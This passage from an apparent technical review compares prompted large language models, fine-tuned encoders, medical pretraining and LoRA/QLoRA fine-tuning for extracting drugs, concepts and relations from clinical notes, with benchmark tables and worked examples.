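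GPT-3 also made errors that would matter to a doctor. When the team asked for discontinued drugs and the note had only active ones, GPT-3 usually listed one or more of the active drugs. The team avoided this problem by asking for every drug and its status. In a sample output in the paper, GPT-3 gave prednisone, antibiotics and another drug a duration of "2 months", but in the note, two months is how long ago the patient was in hospital and how long she had been losing weight.

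Agrawal and colleagues also used GPT-3 without sending it private notes, by training PubMedBERT on GPT-3's answers for the public abbreviations. The smaller model scored 0.90 on that collection, higher than GPT-3. The team could also run it on MIMIC notes, where its accuracy was 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the model pretrained on MIMIC. However, the public snippets may have been in GPT-3's training data.

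Researchers soon disagreed about whether such results would hold more widely. *Large Language Model Is Not a Good Few-shot Information Extractor* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2023) compared prompted and fine-tuned models on nine datasets of general text, varying the number of labelled examples. Prompting did better only when there were very few examples and few types of label. With hundreds of examples, the fine-tuned models were well ahead, because they kept improving while the prompted ones levelled off. On one relation dataset, a fine-tuned encoder was also faster, processing 500 sentences in 1.4 seconds, compared with about two and a half minutes for a prompted OpenAI model.

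Ma and colleagues also found that prompted models tended to report a relation where there was none, much as GPT-3 had listed drugs that nobody had stopped. This is a serious weakness for clinical notes, where nearly all candidate pairs are unrelated. As a remedy, they had a small fine-tuned model handle the easy cases and pass only the doubtful ones to the large model. This raised F1 by 2.4% on average.

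### What medical exams measure

Exam results made prompting look more promising than the extraction results did. *Application of large language models in medicine*, a review by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, reports scores on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Med-PaLM 2, a Google model adapted to medicine, answered 86.5% correctly, about 19 points more than the first Med-PaLM. GPT-4 reached 90.2% with Medprompt, a prompting method that involved no medical training of the model. Human experts scored 87.0%. Because GPT-4 outscored the experts with prompting alone, it was natural to expect that a general model could also read doctors' notes.

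But the question writer has already done much of the reading for an exam question. Suppose a patient in a question develops a dry cough on lisinopril, and the model must choose which of five drugs to prescribe instead. The question writer has picked out the relevant facts, left out the copied text and made sure that exactly one option is right. The model needs to know that losartan lowers blood pressure without usually causing a cough, and a blind guess has a 20% chance of being right.

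The note about lisinopril requires less medical knowledge because it states why the doctor stopped the drug. But a system reading the whole record has to find every such statement without knowing how many there are, copy the exact words, attach each detail to the right drug, and return nothing if there are none. Exam scores don't measure these skills. Liu and colleagues observe that most evaluations of medical language models use exam-style questions, and that the models do poorly on other tasks when they have no preset options to choose from.

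### Twelve datasets and two generations of GPT

*Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two open models on 12 datasets with the best published results from fine-tuned models of the BERT generation. The fine-tuned models averaged 0.65 across the 12 datasets, while GPT-4 averaged 0.49 with five examples in the prompt. GPT-4 outscored them only on the two question-answering datasets.

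Hou, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks*, later repeated much of the comparison with GPT-4o and GPT-5, using the same prompts and data splits. For the first three rows of the table, the GPT models were given five examples in the prompt.

| Task (dataset) | Measure | Fine-tuned small model | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
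| Marking chemicals (BC5CDR) | F1 | 0.950 | 0.798 | 0.874 |
| Marking diseases (NCBI Disease) | F1 | 0.909 | 0.639 | 0.691 |
| Drug interactions (DDI2013) | F1 | 0.792 | 0.328 | 0.786 |
| Exam questions (MedQA) | Accuracy | 0.420 | 0.765 | 0.956 |
| Summarizing papers (PubMed) | ROUGE-L | 0.432 | 0.244 | about 0.21 |

GPT-5 answers nearly all the exam questions correctly but marks diseases in text much less accurately than an encoder a tiny fraction of its size. The exam comparison somewhat favours the GPT models, because the fine-tuned model in that row was trained on questions with four options and tested on questions with five. The extraction comparison probably favours the fine-tuned systems, because many of them were elaborate, and a hospital that simply fine-tuned an encoder might not reach their scores.

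The drug interaction scores need more caution. The score rose from 0.33 with GPT-4 to 0.787 with GPT-4o, and GPT-5 did not improve on that. Disease marking scores show no comparable rise, so some of the gain may come from a difference in how the two teams scored or processed the answers. If the new figure is right, prompting has caught up with fine-tuning on this dataset.

Chen and colleagues found that the best prompted model marked 512 of the 960 disease mentions in the test set exactly right, while a fine-tuned BioBERT marked 863. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, often failed to follow the required format. On the dataset of links between chemicals and proteins, 14% of its zero-shot replies had the wrong form and another 3% did not address the question. GPT-4 had no such failures on that dataset, so its low score, 0.38 against 0.73 for the fine-tuned model, came from wrong answers.

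On document classification, GPT-4 scored about 0.71 on one set of cancer abstracts and the fine-tuned model 0.89. Summaries are harder to score automatically because ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary follows the wording of a reference, penalizes good paraphrases. When two health professionals gave 50 summaries marks out of five, GPT-4's were slightly more accurate than the fine-tuned model's (4.83 against 4.76) and much more readable (4.73 against 4.05), but less complete (3.57 against 4.02). For patient records, the missing content could be the bigger problem.

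All 12 datasets come from research literature or exams, so they give only indirect evidence about clinical notes. Papers are better edited than notes, which should make them easier for any model, but their categories can also be more technical. Some of the errors Hou and colleagues counted were due to flawed reference answers. Medical experts who reviewed disputed exam and diagnosis questions found some reference answers outdated or ambiguous, and sometimes preferred GPT-5's answers.

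### Choosing the examples in the prompt

The studies so far mostly used the same few examples for every passage. In *Relation Extraction Capabilities of LLMs on Clinical Text*, Aidynkyzy, Dikenelli and colleagues (2026) chose examples separately for each sentence and obtained some of the best results for prompting. They took 2,000 sentences from the 2010 i2b2 notes, 1,500 for training and 500 for testing. They also prepared a Turkish translation, which medical students, doctors and a professional translator helped correct. The model had to choose which of eight relations, such as "treatment causes medical problem" or "test reveals medical problem", linked two marked concepts in each sentence.

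Their method, relation-aware retrieval, looks for training sentences that express a similar relation, even if the wording differs. An encoder first turns each sentence, each of its two concepts and its relation label into vectors, written s, a, b and r. The similarity of two training sentences i and j is a weighted sum:

S(i, j) = ⅓ cos(s_i, s_j) + ⅙ cos(a_i, a_j) + ⅙ cos(b_i, b_j) + ⅓ cos(r_i, r_j)

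Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. For each training sentence, the most similar sentences become positive examples and the least similar become negative ones. The team then trained the encoder further to reduce the loss

L = −log [exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) / Σ_j (exp(sim(h, h_j⁺)/τ) + exp(sim(h, h_j⁻)/τ))]

where h is the vector of a sentence, h⁺ that of its positive partner, h_j⁺ and h_j⁻ those of the positive and negative examples in the batch, and τ a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. Lowering L pulls a sentence towards its partner and pushes it away from the others.

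A test sentence has no label, so retrieval compares only the sentence, with a weight of ½, and its two concepts, with a weight of ¼ each. Suppose the test sentence is "Stopped lisinopril because of cough." A training sentence about a rash from amoxicillin might have a sentence similarity of 0.5 and concept similarities of 0.9 and 0.8, for a total of 0.675. One that reads "Stopped the stress test because of fatigue" might score 0.8, 0.4 and 0.5, for a total of 0.625. The rash sentence ranks higher, although its wording is less similar, and gives the model an example of the right relation. The five best matches go into the prompt with their labels.

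With Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, this method reached a micro-F1 of 0.906 in English, compared with 0.822 for five random examples and 0.844 for examples chosen by sentence similarity alone. In Turkish it scored 0.870, and 0.888 with ten examples. The fine-tuned baseline, PURE, which puts markers around the two concepts, scored 0.740 in English and 0.632 in Turkish.

Much of the 17-point gap in English comes from the small training set. When Aidynkyzy and colleagues trained PURE on 13,832 examples instead of 1,500, it scored 0.846 and the gap shrank to 6 points. An earlier fine-tuned system that also used a medical dictionary had scored 0.918 on a different split of the same notes. DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, also scored 0.918 when the examples in the prompt included a short reason for each label. However, with 500 test sentences, the difference between 0.918 and 0.906 is about six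 sentences, and each score has a margin of error of roughly ±2.6 points.

Prompting with five examples also required all 1,500 labelled examples, because the retriever learned from them and searched them all for every test sentence. A hospital would therefore need to annotate as much as for the small PURE model. For a hospital without labels, the more useful result is that Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.798 in English with no examples, better than PURE with 1,500.

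The bigger limitation is that the test contained no unrelated pairs. The annotators had already identified the concepts and the related pairs, so the model only had to choose the type of relation. A system built this way would assign a relation to every pair in a discharge summary, including the many that have none. This may partly explain why Chen and colleagues, whose relation datasets do include unrelated pairs, found that retrieving the nearest examples did not help with relations. Retrieval did help with classification, where GPT-4's score on COVID-19 papers rose from 0.59 with one fixed example to 0.71 with five retrieved ones.

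### Newer models on hospital notes

Published tests lag well behind the models in use. Chen and colleagues' paper appeared in April 2025 but tested a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. The English and Turkish study appeared in January 2026 and tested Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, all of which newer models had already overtaken. Their scores are best treated as a lower limit on what prompting can achieve now.

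Tests of newer models on real notes give mixed results. *Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Health Records* compares seven GPT models with handwritten rules for finding social problems such as a lack of food or insurance. GPT-5 and the smaller o4-mini did best. They recognized "patient needs WIC" as a sign of food insecurity, while the rules had no entry for WIC, a US food programme for women and young children. In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, GPT-5.2 came close to human annotators at identifying which features of the disease a note described, and beat an encoder that had little training data. Both tasks use broad categories and do not penalize a model for marking one word too many.

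GPT-5.2 did less well against an encoder fine-tuned on plenty of labelled data. Dalmia, Mantravadi and Desikan (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Post-Discharge Clinical Action Extraction*, asked models to find the sentences in discharge notes that call for action after the patient goes home, such as repeating a blood test. About 11% of the 15,591 test sentences do. GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 0.813 at finding these sentences, and the best fine-tuned encoder had 0.866. At sorting them into seven categories, GPT-5.2 had a macro F1 of 0.570 and the encoder 0.668. The paper reports that GPT-5.2 won the first task by 0.895 to 0.668, but this compares GPT-5.2's average F1 over two classes with the encoder's average F1 over the seven categories.

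GPT-5.2's weak point was medication changes, where its F1 was 0.405 against the encoder's 0.668. Some of this gap comes from the labels, because the annotators automatically marked everything under "Discharge instructions" as advice to the patient. A model that also recorded an order there to stop Lasix as a medication change could lose points. The models also made real errors. They often missed a sentence saying that doctors had started warfarin, a blood thinner, with a target range for its effect, because the sentence is in the past tense and only implies that someone must keep checking the patient's blood.

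*MedicalBench* (2026), a test built to be difficult, includes the most recent models covered here. Yang, Lyng and colleagues at the health company Optum gave models a discharge summary and one diagnosis or procedure, and asked whether the summary supported it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 did best, each with an F1 of 0.62 without worked examples. Several large models did better than a fine-tuned encoder. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

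An F1 of 0.62 is only slightly better than the 0.60 a system would get by always answering yes. Of the 823 pairs of note and concept, 352 are true matches, so that system would have a precision of 0.43 and a recall of 1. The team deliberately kept only true matches that two earlier OpenAI models had both rejected, so the score is a poor guide to performance on ordinary notes, but the test does show which cases remain hard. GPT-5, which scored 0.56, failed to infer kidney failure from a list of drugs that patients with failing kidneys often take. It also accepted "old myocardial infarction" for a patient whose note said only that doctors could not rule out a current one.

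The wording of the prompt affected results more than the choice among the leading models. Yang, Lyng and colleagues explained in their standard prompt that a note may imply a condition without naming it, as when a low haemoglobin level suggests anaemia. When they removed this guidance, GPT-5's F1 fell from 0.56 to 0.33, and the share of true matches it found fell from 50% to 24%.

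## Whether medical pretraining still helps, 2023–2026

Medical pretraining requires days or weeks of computing and, if the text is hospital notes, access to patients' records. General models have become far larger, and their training text already includes much of the public medical literature. Since 2023, several teams have tested whether further medical training still improves them. Training on research papers has rarely made a large model better at working with clinical notes, while training on the notes themselves has helped in the few studies that tried it.

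### A hospital's three options

*Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (Lehman et al., 2023) considers three options for a hospital that wants to automate a task: pretrain a model on clinical notes and then fine-tune it, fine-tune a general model, or prompt a very large model such as GPT-3. The paper compares 12 models on three tasks built from MIMIC notes. In MedNLI, the model decides whether a doctor's statement follows from a sentence in a note. In RadQA, it finds the words in a radiology report that answer a doctor's question. In CLIP, it finds the sentences in a discharge summary that call for follow-up and sorts them into seven categories.

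To isolate the effect of the training text, the team also trained its own versions of T5 on MIMIC notes alone. T5 is a Google model that generates its answers as text.

| Model | Parameters | Pretraining text | MedNLI accuracy | RadQA F1 | CLIP macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 220 million | General | 0.818 | 0.662 | 0.594 |
| Clinical-T5-Base | 220 million | Notes | 0.855 | 0.710 | 0.652 |
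| T5-Large | 770 million | General | 0.849 | 0.700 | 0.629 |
| Clinical-T5-Large | 770 million | Notes | 0.872 | 0.745 | 0.663 |
| T5-XL | 3 billion | General | 0.869 | 0.729 | 0.640 |
| RoBERTa | 345 million | General | 0.852 | 0.684 | 0.677 |
| BioClinRoBERTa | 345 million | Papers and notes | 0.900 | 0.759 | 0.707 |
| GatorTron | 345 million | Mostly notes | 0.883 | 0.759 | 0.690 |
| PubMedGPT | 2.7 billion | Papers | 0.870 | 0.698 | 0.666 |
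| GPT-3, prompted | 175 billion | Undisclosed | 0.805 | 0.619 | 0.146 |

Clinical-T5-Large matched a general T5 almost four times its size, and the two encoders trained on notes scored higher than both. GPT-3 had the lowest score in every column. Its CLIP score is especially low partly because annotators marked even a bare heading such as "Discharge Instructions:" if follow-up came after it, and a short prompt can't easily convey such habits. Prompting has improved a lot since, and GPT-5.2 reached 0.570 on a very similar task in the study by Dalmia and colleagues.

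All three tasks use MIMIC text, and the clinical T5 models and both clinical encoders were also pretrained on it. This overlap gave the models trained on notes an advantage they might not have at another hospital.

Lehman and colleagues also estimated when a small clinical model repays the cost of its pretraining. Training a model with P parameters on T tokens takes about 6PT operations, and running it takes about 2PT. If a clinical model has P_c parameters and T_p tokens of pretraining, and a ready-made general model has P_g parameters, their total costs are equal after

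T = 3 P_c T_p / (P_g − P_c)

tokens of use, leaving out fine-tuning and differences in vocabulary. For Clinical-T5-Large and T5-XL, this gives 3 × 0.77 × 38 / (3 − 0.77), or about 39 billion tokens. The University of Florida's health system records roughly 15 billion tokens a year, so a single task that reads each note once would take about two and a half years to recover the cost. Several tasks would recover it sooner.

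### How large medical models are made

Most developers now take a general model and continue its pretraining on medical text, rather than train one from scratch. The model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The loss has the same form as BERT's, but it covers every token instead of a hidden 15%. Developers often report perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. They usually then fine-tune the model on many requests paired with good answers. This step, called instruction tuning, teaches the model to answer a question rather than continue the text.

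| Medical model | Base model | Added material |
|---|---|---|
| PMC-LLaMA | Llama | Biomedical papers |
| Meditron | Llama 2 | Papers and clinical guidelines |
| Me-LLaMA | Llama 2 | Papers, MIMIC notes and general text |
| Med42 | Llama 2, later Llama 3 | Exam questions, flashcards and other question-and-answer sets |
| BioMistral | Mistral 7B | Biomedical papers |
| OpenBioLLM | Llama 3 | Undisclosed |
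| MedGemma | Gemma 3 | Medical text and, in some versions, images |
| GatorTronGPT | None | University of Florida notes and general text |
| GatorTronLlama | Llama 3.1 | Clinical notes |

Only three of these nine models are known to have been trained on a large body of clinical notes. Papers are much easier to obtain than notes, and a model trained on notes may later reveal private patient information from them.

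In languages other than English, developers may first have to assemble the medical text. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) started with 428 million German web pages. They had a general model label about 260,000 pages as medical or not, trained a small classifier on those labels, and used it to filter the whole collection down to 7.3 million pages containing 5.1 billion words. They trained three general models on these pages. The training weakened the models' ability to follow instructions, which the team partly restored by blending each new model's weights with those of its original.

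### What a fair comparison requires

A medical model can outscore a general one for reasons unrelated to its medical training, so a fair test compares it with the exact model its developers started from. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a general model, outscored the older medical models Meditron-70B and BioMistral on a public leaderboard of medical questions. A medical model built from Llama 3 would therefore probably outscore Meditron-70B too, even if its medical training had added nothing.

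The choice of prompt can also bias comparisons between medical models and their base models. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, found that one medical model did best when the question followed the heading "\*\*Question\*\*=", while its base model did best with "### Question:". They therefore tried up to 110 combinations of prompt format and worked examples for each model and kept the one that scored best on separate validation questions.

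The last requirement accounts for chance. For each question, Jeong and colleagues subtracted the general model's score from the medical model's (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), then averaged the differences. They redrew the test questions at random 10,000 times, with replacement, to see how much the average varied. They counted a win or a loss only if the middle 95% of these averages excluded zero. Suppose that on a 100-question test, the medical model gets 12 questions right that the general model misses, and misses 9 that the general model gets right. The medical model leads by 3 percentage points, but the interval runs from about −6 to +12, so the result is a tie.

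### Two studies in 2024

*Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models* (Dorfner, Dada and colleagues, 2024) compared medical and general models on case puzzles from two medical journals and on several tests based on clinical notes. These were chosen because the medical models were unlikely to have trained on them. On the *New England Journal of Medicine* cases, OpenBioLLM-70B scored 74.1% and the general model Llama 3 70B scored 74.6%. When asked to name a patient's current problems from a note, OpenBioLLM-70B had an F1 score of 17.7, based on medical terms, and Llama 3 had 29.1.

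The smaller OpenBioLLM-8B scored 17.9% on cases from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, against 57.1% for its general counterpart. A score that low suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer, which better prompting might have fixed. Dorfner and colleagues did not tune the prompts for each model, and some of their pairs were not exact matches. BioMistral, for example, comes from an earlier version of Mistral than the one they compared it with. Med42 was an exception to the general pattern, beating the chat version of Llama 2 by 13 points on the *New England Journal* cases.

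Jeong and colleagues used a stricter method and found a similar result. The first version of their study, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), covered seven medical language models. The extended version covers ten and adds clinical notes and fine-tuning. The table shows the share of comparisons in which the medical model beat, tied with or lost to its own base model.

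| Test | Method | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | No examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge | Three examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Medical knowledge | Fine-tuned | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes | No examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes | Three examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Clinical notes | Fine-tuned | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

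When Jeong and colleagues tuned the prompt only for the medical model and did not account for chance, its win rate on knowledge questions asked without examples rose from 9.0% to 74.2%. Earlier claims of progress may be due in good part to such comparisons.

These losses probably overstate the harm. When the models had to choose one of the answer letters, losses on knowledge questions without examples fell from 34.8% to 14.6%, slightly below the share of wins, so many of the medical models' failures came from answering in the wrong form. Trouble with the answer format can also favour a medical model. Med42 and Clinical-Camel, both built from Llama 2, won most of the comparisons on notes without examples, but their base model had no instruction tuning. Clinical-Camel won none of these comparisons when the prompt included three examples to show the format.

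The study's results may not apply to other tasks, training methods or models. It covers questions with fixed answers, not concept or relation extraction, and the team fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the whole model. Most importantly, nearly all the medical models had learned mainly from papers or question sets, so their ties on clinical notes provide little evidence about models trained on notes.

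### Newer pairs

Some of the best recent evidence comes from Google's Gemma 3 and its medical version, MedGemma, because other teams have tested both at two sizes. Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, gave models the complete records of 183 patients in breast cancer screening or treatment. The models answered 1,664 questions, such as whether a patient had received drug treatment before surgery. The team worded each question two ways and repeated the test with models compressed to 4 bits per weight. Google's own *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the source of the last row, compares the first MedGemma with Gemma 3 on laboratory reports.

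| Test | Gemma 3, 4B | MedGemma, 4B | Gemma 3, 27B | MedGemma, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish records, first wording (accuracy) | 72.6% | 74.5% | 92.7% | 92.1% |
| Finnish records, second wording (accuracy) | 68.2% | 73.1% | 92.8% | 90.0% |
| Finnish records, first wording, compressed (accuracy) | 66.9% | 74.0% | 92.5% | 93.0% |
| Laboratory reports (macro F1) | 83 | 85 | 89 | 69 |

At 27 billion parameters, MedGemma and Gemma differ by only about ten questions on the first wording. Rewording the questions changed MedGemma's score by 2.1 points, more than the medical training appears to have done. The smaller MedGemma did better than Gemma in every row, and its lead was largest when the models were compressed. But a hospital with enough computing power would gain far more from a bigger model than from a medical one, since both 27B models scored above 90% on these records. A lack of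 medical skill does not easily explain the 20-point drop on laboratory reports, which may come from the form of the answers.

Saukkoriipi and colleagues also tested models adapted to Finnish, and these did no better. Llama-Poro-2-8B scored 70.2% and the general Llama 3.1 of the same size scored 79.9%, although the Finnish model could process only the shorter records and so answered fewer questions.

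In *MedJev* (2026), which tested predictions from hospital records, the medical model beat its base model by 0.027 AUROC at predicting deaths in hospital and by 0.024 at predicting stays of more than a week, but it did not improve consistently across tasks.

Another argument for specialised models, made by Wasi (2026) in *Position*, is that pursuing large general models fits poorly with the high risks of medicine. This may justify more testing, but it doesn't show that medical training makes a model more accurate. The stronger case for specialised models separates three possible benefits: medical knowledge, familiarity with notes, and a smaller need for labelled data.

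### Medical knowledge

Pretraining on medical text adds some knowledge. After fine-tuning, the medical models in Jeong and colleagues' study never lost to their base models on knowledge questions, though they gained only 1.6 points on average. Models built from Llama 3 beat their base models less often than those built from Llama 2. This fits the idea that newer general models have already learned most of what medical papers contain. Public collections used to train general models often include PubMed.

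The gain from medical pretraining can be larger in a language with less medical text online. Doll and colleagues tested their models on German medical questions. Average accuracy rose from 49.7% to 56.3% for Mistral 7B and from 59.1% to 64.9% for Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 71.9% to 73.5% for a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. Only the first two gains are larger than chance would readily explain. Even after this training, both small models scored well below the larger model without it. A six-point gain may still be worthwhile for a hospital that must run a small model on its own computers.

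Exam-style questions don't measure skill with clinical notes. In Lehman and colleagues' comparison, GatorTron scored 10 points below PubMedGPT on the US medical licensing exam but beat it on all three tasks that used clinical notes.

### Familiarity with notes

Lehman and colleagues' study contains one strictly matched test of whether pretraining on clinical notes helps. Continuing to pretrain the general-purpose T5-Base on MIMIC notes raised accuracy on MedNLI from 0.818 to 0.852, F1 on RadQA from 0.662 to 0.689, and macro F1 on CLIP from 0.594 to 0.605. Training the same architecture on notes from scratch worked better still, perhaps because the team had not found the best learning rate for continued training. But T5-Base is very small by current standards, and all of the test notes came from the same hospital as the pretraining notes.

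In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained larger models, called Lang1, from scratch on 80 billion tokens of notes from New York University's hospitals and 627 billion tokens of web text. They tested them on five predictions, including whether a patient would soon return to hospital and whether an insurer would refuse to pay. After fine-tuning, the Lang1 model with 1 billion parameters beat both a general Llama of the same size and a fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model, by 0.036 to 0.068 AUROC. Training it took about 30 days on 64 GPUs and cost roughly $180,000.

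Some of the lead over the 70-billion-parameter model may come from the set-up. Jiang and colleagues cut every note to 512 tokens, although the discharge notes average about 1,000 words, so the larger model could not use its ability to read long texts. They also fine-tuned the larger model only with LoRA but adjusted all the parameters of the smaller models. The comparison with the small Llama is fairer, but Lang1 was not built from Llama, so the two differ in more than their exposure to notes.

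A test on another hospital's records supports the idea that Lang1 learned something general about notes. The team fine-tuned Lang1 and the small Llama to predict readmission, once on New York data and once on Boston data from MIMIC-III, and tested every version on Boston patients. Lang1 did better than the small Llama with both training sets.

Even with pretraining on notes, Lang1 still needed fine-tuning. Without it, the model's predictions stayed close to chance or below it throughout pretraining, while its reading comprehension scores rose. Evidently, a model can get better at predicting text without getting better at predicting what will happen to a patient. *BioMamba* reports lower perplexity on biomedical text at every model size it tested, but that is only indirect evidence that a model will be more useful in a hospital.

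Evidence from other languages is limited. In *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026) found that an encoder pretrained on Japanese clinical records did no better than one pretrained on Wikipedia, but they tested both on published case reports, which are more polished than clinical notes.

### Scarce labels

A hospital with only a few dozen labelled notes has the most to gain from pretraining on clinical text, because a model can learn little about how clinicians write from so few examples. Lehman and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 100% of the labelled data. On RadQA and CLIP, the models pretrained on clinical notes had their largest lead over the others at 5% and 10%, and the gap shrank as the amount of labelled data increased. On CLIP, every fine-tuned model beat GPT-3, even when fine-tuned on only five labelled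 discharge summaries. On RadQA, GPT-3 beat the small clinical models when they were fine-tuned on just 49 labelled questions, but not when they had more.

Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the number of labelled discharge notes from 100 to more than 360,000. Lang1's lead over general Llama models was largest when there were few labels. With the full set, the pretrained model still scored 0.07 AUROC higher than an identical model that started with random weights, but that comparison measures the combined value of pretraining on notes and web text.

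Pretraining on medical papers doesn't seem to reduce the need for labelled examples as much. Several of the clinical-note tests in Jeong and colleagues' study had fewer than 500 labelled training examples, and one had only 319. The medical models still tied with their base models in nine out of ten comparisons after fine-tuning.

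## Fine-tuning large models for extraction, 2023–2026

Prompted models were still less accurate than fine-tuned encoders at marking and linking concepts, so developers began fine-tuning large models too. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, and for a model with many billions of parameters this takes more memory than most hospitals have. LoRA and QLoRA need far less memory because they leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small set of added ones. Large models trained this way now usually extract concepts and relations more accurately than encoders do, but the difference is often small when labelled notes are plentiful, and the large models take longer to run.

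### LoRA

Most of a language model's parameters are the weights in large matrices. When a vector x reaches a matrix W₀, the model multiplies the two and passes on the result. Ordinary fine-tuning changes W₀ to W₀ + ΔW, where ΔW has as many weights as W₀ itself. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, instead kept W₀ fixed and built the change from two thin matrices, B and A:

h = W₀x + (α/r)BAx

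Here h is the output, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the update. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is small. Training adjusts only A and B.

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B and A have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 weights each, so training adjusts 131,072 weights, or about 0.8% of the original number. But the update can shift the output in only 16 independent directions, while a full ΔW could use 4,096. Hu, Shen and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to one task requires few directions. In their experiments with GPT-3, a rank of one or two was enough, even for matrices with a full rank of 12,288.

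B starts at zero, so the model behaves as before when training begins. After training, developers can add the update to W₀ and store the sum, which is the same size as W₀, so the model runs no slower. They can also keep A and B in a separate file and swap files when the task changes. For GPT-3, one file took up 35 megabytes, while a full copy of the model took up 350 gigabytes. One copy of the model with files for a hundred tasks would need about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

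### QLoRA

LoRA still needs the whole model in memory during training. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reduced the memory required by storing each frozen weight in 4 bits instead of 16. Ordinary fine-tuning of a 65-billion-parameter model takes more than 780 gigabytes, or about 12 bytes per parameter, because the training software stores several other numbers alongside each weight. In 4-bit form, the weights take up about 33 gigabytes, and training fits on one 48-gigabyte GPU.

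Four bits can represent only 16 values. QLoRA therefore splits the weights into blocks of 64 and divides each block by its largest absolute value, so that every weight falls between −1 and 1. It then replaces each weight with the nearest of 16 fixed levels. Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve, so the levels lie closer together near zero, where most of the weights are. Each time the model uses a matrix, the software expands it to 16 bits for the multiplication. A and B stay in 16 bits.

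On general language tests, QLoRA matched full fine-tuning, but only when every linear layer had its own update. Hu, Shen and colleagues had updated only the attention layers, which relate words to one another. When Dettmers and colleagues updated only some of the attention matrices, their large models fell short of full fine-tuning. Changing the rank of the updates made no difference.

### Extraction as instructions and questions

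To fine-tune a generative model for extraction, developers turn each annotated note into a request and a correct answer. For "Stopped lisinopril because of cough; started losartan 50 mg daily", the request might be to list all drugs and side effects, and the answer would name lisinopril, losartan and cough in a fixed format. Training lowers the loss

L = −Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

where x is the request with the note, y_t is token t of the answer, and y_<t stands for the tokens before it. This also teaches the model the annotators' habits.

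Relations can take the same form, for example a yes-or-no question about whether lisinopril caused the cough. Since every task is now text in and text out, developers can mix several datasets in one training run. This is called multi-task instruction tuning, and it is meant to make the model better at handling labels it has not seen before.

Encoders can also extract information by answering questions. *Clinical Concept and Relation Extraction Using Prompt-based Machine Reading Comprehension* (2023) describes a version of GatorTron that receives a question together with the note and marks where each answer starts and ends. One question asks for the drugs. Further questions ask for the strength, frequency and other details of each drug, so each answer identifies both a detail and the drug it belongs to. If a note gives a strength of 50 mg for losartan and none for lisinopril, "What is the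 strength of losartan?" should return "50 mg", and the same question about lisinopril should return nothing.

The question format also shortens the list of candidates. A typical discharge summary from the 2018 contest has about 53 drug mentions, so asking about eight kinds of detail for each would take 424 questions, while a pair classifier would have to check about 6,000 pairs. On notes from the same source as the training notes, the question format raised GatorTron's F1 by 1.1% for concepts and 9.6% for end-to-end relations.

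A second study from the GatorTron group suggests that the question format accounts for much of the advantage of generative models. *Generative Large Language Models Are All-purpose Text Analytics Engines* (2023) keeps the 20-billion-parameter GatorTronGPT frozen and trains only a soft prompt, a series of numbers that takes the place of written instructions. In extracting relations about patients' social circumstances, GatorTronGPT beat models with task-specific classifiers by about 7%, but it beat the question-answering version of GatorTron by only 1%.

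### Nine set-ups on five datasets

Peng and colleagues, also from the GatorTron group, ran the broadest of these comparisons. They trained seven models in nine set-ups, because they used each of the two GatorTron encoders twice, once with classifiers and once with questions. They used the four datasets described at the start of this reference and a private set of 829 University of Florida notes, annotated for social circumstances such as employment. The 2010 notes had no relations in this study, so the relation scores cover the other four datasets.

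| Set-up | Parameters | Concepts, average F1 | Relations, average F1 | Relations, n2c2 2018 | Relations, RadGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, full fine-tuning | 340 million | 0.874 | 0.833 | 0.956 | 0.699 |
| GatorTron, full fine-tuning | 345 million | 0.877 | 0.832 | 0.958 | 0.693 |
| GatorTron, full fine-tuning | 9 billion | 0.881 | 0.838 | 0.958 | 0.706 |
| GatorTron, questions and LoRA | 345 million | 0.865 | 0.851 | 0.936 | 0.736 |
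| GatorTron, questions and LoRA | 9 billion | 0.895 | 0.866 | 0.961 | 0.755 |
| GatorTronGPT, LoRA | 5 billion | 0.888 | 0.884 | 0.964 | 0.818 |
| GatorTronGPT, LoRA | 20 billion | 0.890 | 0.886 | 0.966 | 0.821 |
| Llama 3.1, LoRA | 8 billion | 0.896 | 0.894 | 0.961 | 0.845 |
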